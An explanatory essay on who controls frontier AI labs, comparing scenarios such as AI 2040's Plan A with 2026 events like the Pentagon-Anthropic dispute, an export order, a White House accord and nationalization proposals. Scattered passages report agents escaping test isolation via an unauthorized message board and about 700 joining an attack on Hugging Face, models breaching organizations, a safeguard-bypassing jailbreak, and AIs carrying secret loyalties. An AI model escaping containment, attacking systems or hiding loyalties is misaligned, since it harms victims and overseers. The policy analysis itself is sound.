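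The dates in the table below come mainly from the Japanese trade site ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Period | What happens to AI development | Who decides at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | Companies race | Each company's executives |
| 2029 | Training of new models stops, while existing ones stay in use | The American and Chinese leaders |
| 2030 to 2035 | Training resumes under a rising ceiling, up to the level of the best human experts | Both governments set the ceiling, and companies choose what to build below it |
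| 2035 to 2039 | The ceiling stays put while researchers work on alignment | Both governments |
| From 2040 | The limits loosen and superintelligence follows | Human leaders for ordinary policy, aligned AIs for nuclear weapons |

By 2030 most of the world's countries belong to the Consortium, the body that manages AI development under the agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes most members as observers who barely have a vote, and who follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. In effect, the United States and China make the decisions. They must agree to raise the ceiling on AI capability, so either can block an increase. The decisions may rest with even fewer people, since in one scene the President and Xi Jinping work out capability limits by telephone. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that such decisions normally go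 through official procedures.

### What the companies keep

Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still train models and sell them for business use. They keep their model weights private but lose nearly all their other secrets. Under "total research transparency", anyone may see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Outsiders may also run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. According to tportal, *AI 2040* proposes giving the public access to the advanced models that companies now keep for internal testing. Kokotajlo expects the companies to dislike this.

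The rules on hardware are equally intrusive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, chip buyers and data centers must all register and admit inspectors, and buyers need permission to resell their chips. A data center that trains AI must report basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, to a public database, and there must be a way to prove that it is running the code its operator says it is.

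In AI 2040, the two governments can refuse a license or forbid a model above the ceiling. They can also ban particular lines of research, though they have no fixed list of what to ban. Each government looks at what the other is doing, and if one objects to something, they discuss it "and perhaps agree to ban it".

This could be hard to manage with many companies in many countries, partly because enforcing a ceiling on capability depends on tests that may miss improvements. A LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, with the approval of a lenient national regulator. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show it. American officials have to investigate while defending their own companies against complaints from China and India.

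Under these rules, officials can stop a company from training a model above the ceiling, even if the company would use it only internally. But the rules don't oblige a company to build a particular model when an official orders it to, so companies still choose what to build within the limits governments set.

Once the research is public under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so taking over any single lab would give an executive or a government much less power. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the US government closes five rivals to strengthen one lab.

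The American government also collects revenue from the use of AI and robots and pays it to citizens as a dividend. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

### Protection against a single ruler

Plan A would remove the secrecy that Kastner's chief executive relies on. Cotra argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that openness would make it much harder for a company to insert secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies may depend on. AIs from other companies and countries would also watch each company's models and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

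The chips in the licensed data centers eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either Washington or Beijing halt them at any time. This restrains heads of state, because if an American president tried to race secretly to superintelligence, Beijing could stop the computers. AI 2040 calls this standoff "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. By 2035 AI and robots do about 85 percent of the work in the economy, so a halt would be devastating. That makes the threat effective, but it also means a false alarm could be very damaging.

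In 2040, once researchers are sure the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but if one of them attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AIs refuse.

These measures protect the two countries from each other better than they protect citizens from their own government. A president might give licenses to friendly companies, or use AI to win an election, without giving Beijing any reason to halt the chips. Openness about research reveals how a company trained a model, but not what a president asks the model to do. And the AI gets its veto only after two governments have controlled the most important technology in the world for a decade.

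*AI 2040* describes its account of how America would govern itself under Plan A as especially uncertain and further outside its authors' expertise. A day after the scenario appeared, Larsen (2026) published *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, which asks for competing scenarios that work out other proposals in similar depth.

### The alternatives to Plan A

The scenario contrasts Plan A with four other American responses. A column by the Japanese company Timewell summarizes them as sabotaging China (Plan B), spending some of America's lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

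Plan D leaves decisions to company executives for as long as humans can make them, which AI 2040 doesn't expect to be long. Plan C requires someone with a lead who is willing to use it up by slowing down. AI 2040 doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead or would slow down voluntarily. Plan B makes the government an active participant in the race, including through sabotage abroad, but doesn't determine who runs the domestic labs.

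Plan S, the most serious alternative, would bar every company and government from building a more capable system. The main worry in AI 2040 is that the agreement would collapse before anyone had made good use of the time, and the race would then resume where it had stopped. Astral Codex Ten cites the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States let expire in 2026 after its suspension over Ukraine.

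Some readers suggested dismantling the chip industry as well, so that it could not resume quickly. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make cheating more rewarding. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a cheater little advantage, because everyone else would have far more computing power. Without new chips, the same project might be the leading lab, and a state would own it.

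### Whether a president would choose it

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. Astral Codex Ten largely concedes the point about the United States, which the scenario makes wise "by narrative fiat", though every other country was meant to behave realistically. The post defends the plan as a minimum standard that other proposals should have to beat, and as something governments could adopt in a crisis. This is a fair defense of the plan as a recommendation, but it doesn't make governments more likely to choose it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommends reading the scenario and working on its problems, but he doesn't endorse enacting it as written.

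A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post made a more specific objection, that the government never takes over the companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, and that candidates competing to sound decisive on AI will find that no other promise sounds as decisive as a takeover. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands while making a deal with China.

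The legal part of this objection is weak because the Defense Production Act no longer allows seizure. Private ownership is not much of an obstacle to an agreement either. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

The political part is much stronger. A president can begin a takeover without asking China, whereas Plan A needs Chinese consent, new monitoring equipment and companies that give up their secrets. Cotra, whose organization METR evaluates AI systems, says this last step would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to destroy extremely valuable intellectual property. The United States would also lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. A frightened president would probably start with whatever he could order alone, and an agreement with China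 might come only after the state had absorbed the labs.

### The power to halt the chips

Several critics called the chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten replies that the chip rules resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent.

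The reply is a good answer to the charge of mass surveillance, since most of the paperwork would fall on chip factories and large data centers. It is less convincing on government power, because no drug regulator can stop every pharmacy in the country at once, and none shares its authority with a foreign rival. The comparison also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need huge data centers. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that if ordinary university hardware became sufficient, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and that preventing this entirely might require measures that look authoritarian.

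### Research that needs few chips

A LessWrong commenter argued that if researchers share their ideas freely, someone will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules for data centers useless. The commenter wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime. The United States has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War, so such controls can last.

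The authors answered that Plan A does slow this research down. The Consortium steers companies toward improving their models with more computing power instead of better algorithms. Companies also have less reason to look for discoveries they would have to publish, because they couldn't profit from keeping them secret. The commenter replied that most advances in AI came from people who gave them away. For example, Google published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on.

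One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another noted that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's labs, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and each could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing. The critic still thought a delay was worthwhile. One author conceded that Plan S, which resembles the critic's position, might be better than Plan A.

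Much depends on how likely such a breakthrough is. A reply on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare. The authors also calculate that a project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One reader found this baffling because, without the agreement, the race would have produced superintelligence within about a year.

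Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. With 1.5 percent of a country's chips, a project would need about 67 years to do one year of that country's computing, so an estimate of ten or fifteen years already allows for substantial improvements in algorithms or hardware. If the improvements were ten times larger than that, the secret project could finish in about a year and become the leading lab without ever having been inspected.

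## How far Washington moved toward control of the labs in 2026

In *AI 2027*, the White House adds a clause to OpenBrain's contract to gain more say over the company, and OpenBrain accepts. The Pentagon tried to add a similar clause to Anthropic's contract in early 2026, and Anthropic refused. The government blacklisted Anthropic, and in June it issued an order that led the company to withdraw two models. Officials also discussed taking shares in the labs, and the President signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. By December, the government had not taken over any of the labs.

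### The contract clause that Anthropic refused

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, even where they were legal. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would make the law the only limit on what the military did with Claude. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. These dates come from a federal appeals court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

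Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and reportedly suggested it would let him take the technology on whatever terms the Pentagon wanted. If he had invoked it and won in court, officials could have used a model in ways its maker had forbidden, which would have been a large step toward state absorption. He instead chose a blacklist, which is for goods that the country can't trust, nearly the opposite of the act's premise that its defense needs them. The blacklist was probably easier to defend, because government lawyers only had to show that the supplier posed a risk. Under the act, they would have had to argue that Claude without its restrictions was an existing product, which Rozenshtein considers an open question.

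Hegseth announced the blacklisting on February 27 and formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a "supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The administration also told other federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and told military contractors to stop doing even unrelated business with it. The instruction to contractors was potentially the most damaging, because Anthropic needs cloud computing to train and run its models, and buys it from companies such as Amazon and Google that also sell it to the Pentagon.

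### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and she found no hostile motive in Anthropic's behavior. She also called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Under her ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon may reject Claude over Anthropic's terms and buy another product, but it may not use the dispute to damage the company's unrelated business. Lin permanently blocked the wider sanctions.

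The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the judges did not reject Lin's reasoning, because the law in her case was narrower. They held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. In their view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the military can do with it, even if the company can't touch the model after delivery.

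The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The fear is reasonable for any software with built-in refusals, but the evidence for it was fairly weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in his favor because the case concerned national security.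 Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did require malicious intent.

The majority also found that the department had skipped a procedure the law requires before it excludes a supplier, but treated the error as harmless. Seventeen former national security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, objected to that conclusion in an October 20 brief, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, and called the process a sham. They also argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted.

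The ruling could affect every American lab. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic firms whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Officials still can't order a lab to drop a restriction, but they can make it expensive for the lab to keep it.

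On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

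Until then, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. However, according to Mondaq, contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's order still protects the rest of Anthropic's business.

So far, the dispute suggests that a chief executive can refuse an order to let a model be used in a particular way and still keep the company. Anthropic lost defense work, but it still sets the terms for using Claude, and in November it held the largest initial public offering in history. The Pentagon lost a supplier but apparently still wants its products. The former officials' brief cites the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. A smaller lab that relied on defense contracts might have given in by the deadline.

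### An export order that closed two models to everyone

On June 12 the government went further than it had in the contract dispute. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the advanced models the company had just released. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, that let users scan software for security flaws. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans (Siddiqui 2026, *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*). The company protested that the weakness in its safeguards was minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had it too.

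The order effectively gave American officials the power to block a release, though no law gives them that power over AI models in general. They used export controls, which treat giving a foreigner access to a sensitive technology as an export. An online service has trouble checking the nationality of millions of users, so an order restricting foreigners' access can shut it down for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which gave the government some say over who could use the models inside the lab. It worked immediately, whereas in *AI 2027* the government takes two months to exclude some of OpenBrain's foreign staff through a new security clearance requirement.

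In this case, an official wanted to hold back a model that the chief executive wanted to sell, and the official prevailed. But the shutdown did not end Anthropic's frontier business. By September 1 it was releasing an upgraded version of Fable, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). The order also did not let officials choose what Anthropic trained next.

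In the same month, President Trump set up the voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. It gives officials a chance to learn about a model early, when an emergency order would do less damage to customers, but they have no veto because labs can decline to take part.

### The summer's break-ins

The events that alarmed the public most came later. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had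 breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of the company's own risk scale. In *AI 2027*, officials respond to a similar discovery about Agent-2 by imposing new security rules on OpenBrain. With Astra, OpenAI itself decided to sell a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and to limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Later in September, OpenAI also decided to pause training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

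Officials responded with a Senate inquiry, the voluntary accord of September 29 and a task force in October. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also confirmed that it was investigating the industry, though Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. None of these measures let officials stop a training run.

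The government reacted less forcefully to 700 agents attacking a company than it had to one jailbreak in June. Part of the difference may be legal, because export law fits a model that foreigners can use but is of little help when agents escape from a test inside an American lab. Hostility to Anthropic may also explain some of it. A judge later found that the administration had retaliated against the company in March, but there is no public evidence that hostility was the motive in June.

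### The accord of September 29

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal duties. The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into computer systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

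Trump described this approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A lab can presumably hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. Officials get the reports only if the company shares them.

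The promise about directors also changes little at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose boards have attracted the most attention. OpenAI's foundation already has a safety committee that can stop a release, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who obstruct him.

The accord may still influence later legislation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. A company that has publicly called these controls critical will find it harder to tell Congress they are unworkable.

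The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A formal voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might have given the companies some protection, but the accord is only a statement of intentions. Private lawsuits could discourage the labs from slowing down together, even when the President and all of the labs' chief executives favor cooperation on safety.

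### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name doesn't imply that anyone has built a superintelligence, because a September order had required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

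The Force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. Its first task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around February 1, 2027. The administration is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. None of its announced tasks involves licensing a model, inspecting a lab or stopping a training run.

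The Force's members, however, have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and take them to court. Michael's department buys AI and, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, can exclude a supplier whose restrictions it dislikes. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which could tell the President that a lab has spies on its staff. If the Force agreed on a policy, its members could use these powers together to put pressure on a lab without any new law.

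The closest equivalent to the Force in the scenarios is the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, but that committee includes OpenBrain's leaders and makes decisions about the company's AI. No lab executive sits on the Force, and its members have no vote inside any company. The industry does have a sympathetic member in Kupor. Before he joined the government, he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

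A month later, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that, when the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI. The task force has instructions to fight misuse of AI and to support innovation "without burdensome regulation". A few senior officials could therefore influence which labs face prosecution, and this influence would be hard for outsiders to see.

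### Shares without a vote

In June and again in the autumn, Trump spoke about government stakes in the labs, with the Intel deal as his model. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of Intel, the chipmaker. According to Intel's announcement, the money came from federal grants that the company had won but not yet received. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions.

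U.S. officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake.

A 5 percent federal stake on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel would leave all decisions with the company. Even ordinary voting shares would give the government little control over OpenAI, because its foundation appoints the directors. A security clearance requirement would give officials more influence over the lab than a 5 percent stake.

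A stake could even make the government less willing to restrain a lab. If the Treasury owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever officials delayed one of the company's models and gain when the Pentagon chose OpenAI over Anthropic. A fund that held the same share of every leading lab would have no reason to favor one, but it would still lose money if they all slowed down.

The Intel deal would also be hard to repeat with the labs. Intel was owed federal money, which the government converted into shares. The labs have no comparable grants, so the government would have to pay cash or offer something else, such as contracts or lighter regulation. If a lab gave up shares in return for lighter regulation, the government would gain a stake in the lab but lose some of its control over it.

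### Two labs ask for binding limits

On November 30, both Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the government could halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily.

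Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* described Amodei's proposals as more detailed than OpenAI's.

Amodei was asking Congress to give the government power to stop his company's work while his lawyers were asking a court to limit the Pentagon's power over the company. The two requests are consistent because a government veto prevents a lab from building or releasing something dangerous, while the Pentagon's demand would have made Anthropic allow a use it considered wrong. Under Amodei's proposed law, an official could stop a training run but could not order the company to supply a model for autonomous weapons.

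Of the year's serious proposals, only majority ownership would transfer more control to the American government than such a law. A power over releases alone would leave a lab free to use a new model internally, but this law would also let the government stop the lab from using that model to build its successor. The waiting period of at least two months between one model and the training of the next targets the stage when OpenBrain moves fastest in *AI 2027*. Amodei doesn't go as far as *AI 2040*, which imposes a ceiling on capability in agreement with China, and he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

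There are commercial reasons to be skeptical. A rule that slows every lab protects whichever lab is ahead, and Amodei also backs three bills that would hold back Chinese rivals by tightening controls on chip exports. But Anthropic has already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of one lab's lead over another.

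Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterms have made a safety law more likely, though Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

The table places the year's steps and proposals on the scale from contract to ownership.

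| Step or proposal | Nearest degree of control | Can officials overrule the lab's executives? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic | Procurement contract | No, but they can punish a refusal |
| Export order of June 12 | Power to block a release | Yes, over who may use two models |
| Review before release, June | A weak form of officials inside the company | No, because labs can decline |
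| White House accord | Below the scale, since the auditors are private | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Below the scale | No, though its members have powers of their own |
| Stake on Intel's terms (proposed) | Ownership without control | No |
| Amodei's law (proposed) | Power to block a release, extended to training | Yes, to stop work but not to order it |
| Sanders's 50 percent stake (proposed) | Ownership | Yes, if the law also overrides founders' special votes |

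### For and against nationalization

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in the online publication Zeteo in October that the country needs to nationalize the AI companies. The events of the summer lend his argument considerable support. Private firms built agents that attacked other companies, and the firms decided for themselves when to stop and resume training. The accord left them in charge of their own inspections. Few people would accept a promise to hire an auditor from a private laboratory that had released a dangerous virus three times in one summer.

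Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, had made the opposite case in June. He rejects both full public ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalization. In debates about AI, that term usually covers contracts and clearances, but he uses it for equity stakes and shared profits. He argues mainly that people discover which ideas work through competition. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows the dangers for innovation and free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

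Thierer's argument about competition is strong against a single national lab and against a state that owns part of one company and regulates its rivals. It is weaker against a passive stake, because a shareholder without a vote doesn't choose technical approaches. It also does little to address the worry about runaway agents, since competition gives each lab a reason to test less and release sooner. But his preference for general regulation is compatible with a law like the one Amodei proposed five months later. Such a law could deal with many of the dangers that make nationalization attractive and still leave several companies competing.

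The Anthropic dispute is a more serious problem for the case for nationalization. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have asked the President to order the restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance removed. He would not have needed a contract clause, a deadline or a blacklist, and no company could have taken the matter to court. Supporters of nationalization could reply that a public lab should answer to Congress and operate under laws that forbid such uses. Congress would have to pass those laws before the takeover, while the companies can still refuse.

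## What sends a scenario toward the company or the state

In 2026 American officials forced one lab to withdraw two models and barred it from defense work, but executives still ran every leading lab at the end of the year. Some scenarios also leave executives in charge, while others put officials above or beside them. The table compares what triggered each change of control, or attempted change, and the result.

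| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Frightening demonstrations, perhaps Chinese spies in the labs | Merger through defense contracts | State absorption |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | Leaked memo about a misaligned model | Expanded contract | Joint control |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A shrinking lead over China | Defense Production Act and a bargain with rival executives | Joint control of a merged project |
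| *AI 2027*, China | Too few chips to keep up | State orders and chip allocation | State absorption |
| Omega Team | None, because governments know nothing | Shell companies and persuasion | Company retention |
| Silicon Blackmail | Laws that the companies dislike | Threats to withdraw services | Company retention |
| Quiet takeover | The chief executive's fear of nationalization | AIs with secret loyalties | One executive rules from behind a joint committee |
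| *AI 2040* | Frightening advances and fear of losing to China | Agreement with China, licenses and a ceiling on capability | Governments set limits, and companies choose what to build within them |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term | Blacklist | Company retention |
| Export order, June 2026 | A jailbreak | Export controls | Company retention, without two models |

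Alarming advances lead to a government project in Aschenbrenner's forecast, a treaty with China in *AI 2040* and a restriction on two models in June 2026, so alarm alone doesn't explain why a government would take over a lab that it could regulate. A regulator can forbid a release, require a test or fine a company, but it can't easily choose what the company builds next. A trigger gives officials a reason to take over a lab only if they need to direct its work themselves or think the company would evade or defeat any rule they wrote.

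### A visible jump in capability

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in The Cairo Review, lists four American triggers for nationalization. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, AI research or strategic planning. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations, the state will want to use it and keep it from everyone else. The article argues that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too dangerous to launch like ordinary products.

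A government can get most of what a takeover would provide by being a customer with the power to block releases. According to reports in early June, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, while Anthropic still owned and ran the model. The argument for a takeover is stronger when the armed forces depend on a model whose maker can refuse a mission, and the article lists military dependence as a separate trigger. Even then, commanders need only a copy of the model and permission to use it, unless they also want a say in how the company improves it.

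The government also has to notice a jump in AI capability before it can respond, and the most important jump in these scenarios, AI that speeds up AI research, happens inside the company. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a workshop where the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about this kind of system. One participant thought the system might not grab the government's attention, and that the government would respond to some later milestone instead.

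### Theft, leaks and accidents

The risk of model weight theft gives the state a role that no company can fill. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that stopping a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. However, the government can help without taking control of the lab, and a takeover can't recover a stolen copy. Theft is more likely to lead to state control gradually, through the security measures taken in response. If the only sufficiently secure data center belongs to the government, a lab that moves in will find it hard to refuse the government's demands.

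A leak or an accident suggests that officials didn't know what a company was doing. The Cairo Review calls this "loss of visibility" and gives the example of a training run that regulators learn about too late or can't evaluate independently. Officials who discover that a company hid something from them have good reason to distrust its future reports. This justifies putting inspectors inside the lab, as officials eventually do with managers in *AI 2027*. But if inspectors can see everything, the government loses most of its need to run the lab itself.

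At the workshop, one participant suggested that a sudden disaster could lead to nationalization, while another doubted that officials would know so little about a lab's progress as to be surprised by it. The break-ins of summer 2026 did surprise people, and the government responded with inquiries and a voluntary accord. An accident can even make ownership less attractive, since a government that owns the lab will get the blame for the next one.

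### Fear of the company's own power

This trigger is the most directly relevant to who should decide. Regulation relies on the company obeying, and a company with superintelligence might not have to. It could threaten to withdraw services the economy depends on, or use its AIs against the officials who supervise it.

A state takeover gives the same power to a president, so people who fear both company and state control will prefer a committee or several competing labs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Technical Governance Team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are unsure whether having more projects would spread power more evenly. Several labs could still produce enormous inequality, and someone who wanted to seize power could still use extortion. Competition would at least preserve the rival AIs that might expose a plot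 like the one in Kastner's story.

### A rival country and rival firms

If China is catching up, rules that restrain American labs look like the wrong response. Takeover most clearly offers something that regulation doesn't in this case, because a merger could give the leading lab more chips than it could buy. Five of the eleven workshop participants thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build a system if an adversary had very advanced AI. Two pointed out that the companies are already trying to build such a system, so compulsion would add little. The gain from a takeover must therefore come from pooling chips and people, and it may be smaller than the loss if the merger takes a year to work.

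According to an article in The Cairo Review, the Chinese government has little need to seize a private AI lab because it has so many other ways to steer one, and a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers who made the lab valuable. The article predicts that the government would first use licensing, control of computing power and direct instructions, even in a crisis over Taiwan.

The US and Chinese governments can also alarm each other, with each treating the other's partial control over AI labs as a reason to increase its own. Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security, while many Americans regard Chinese labs as already effectively nationalized.

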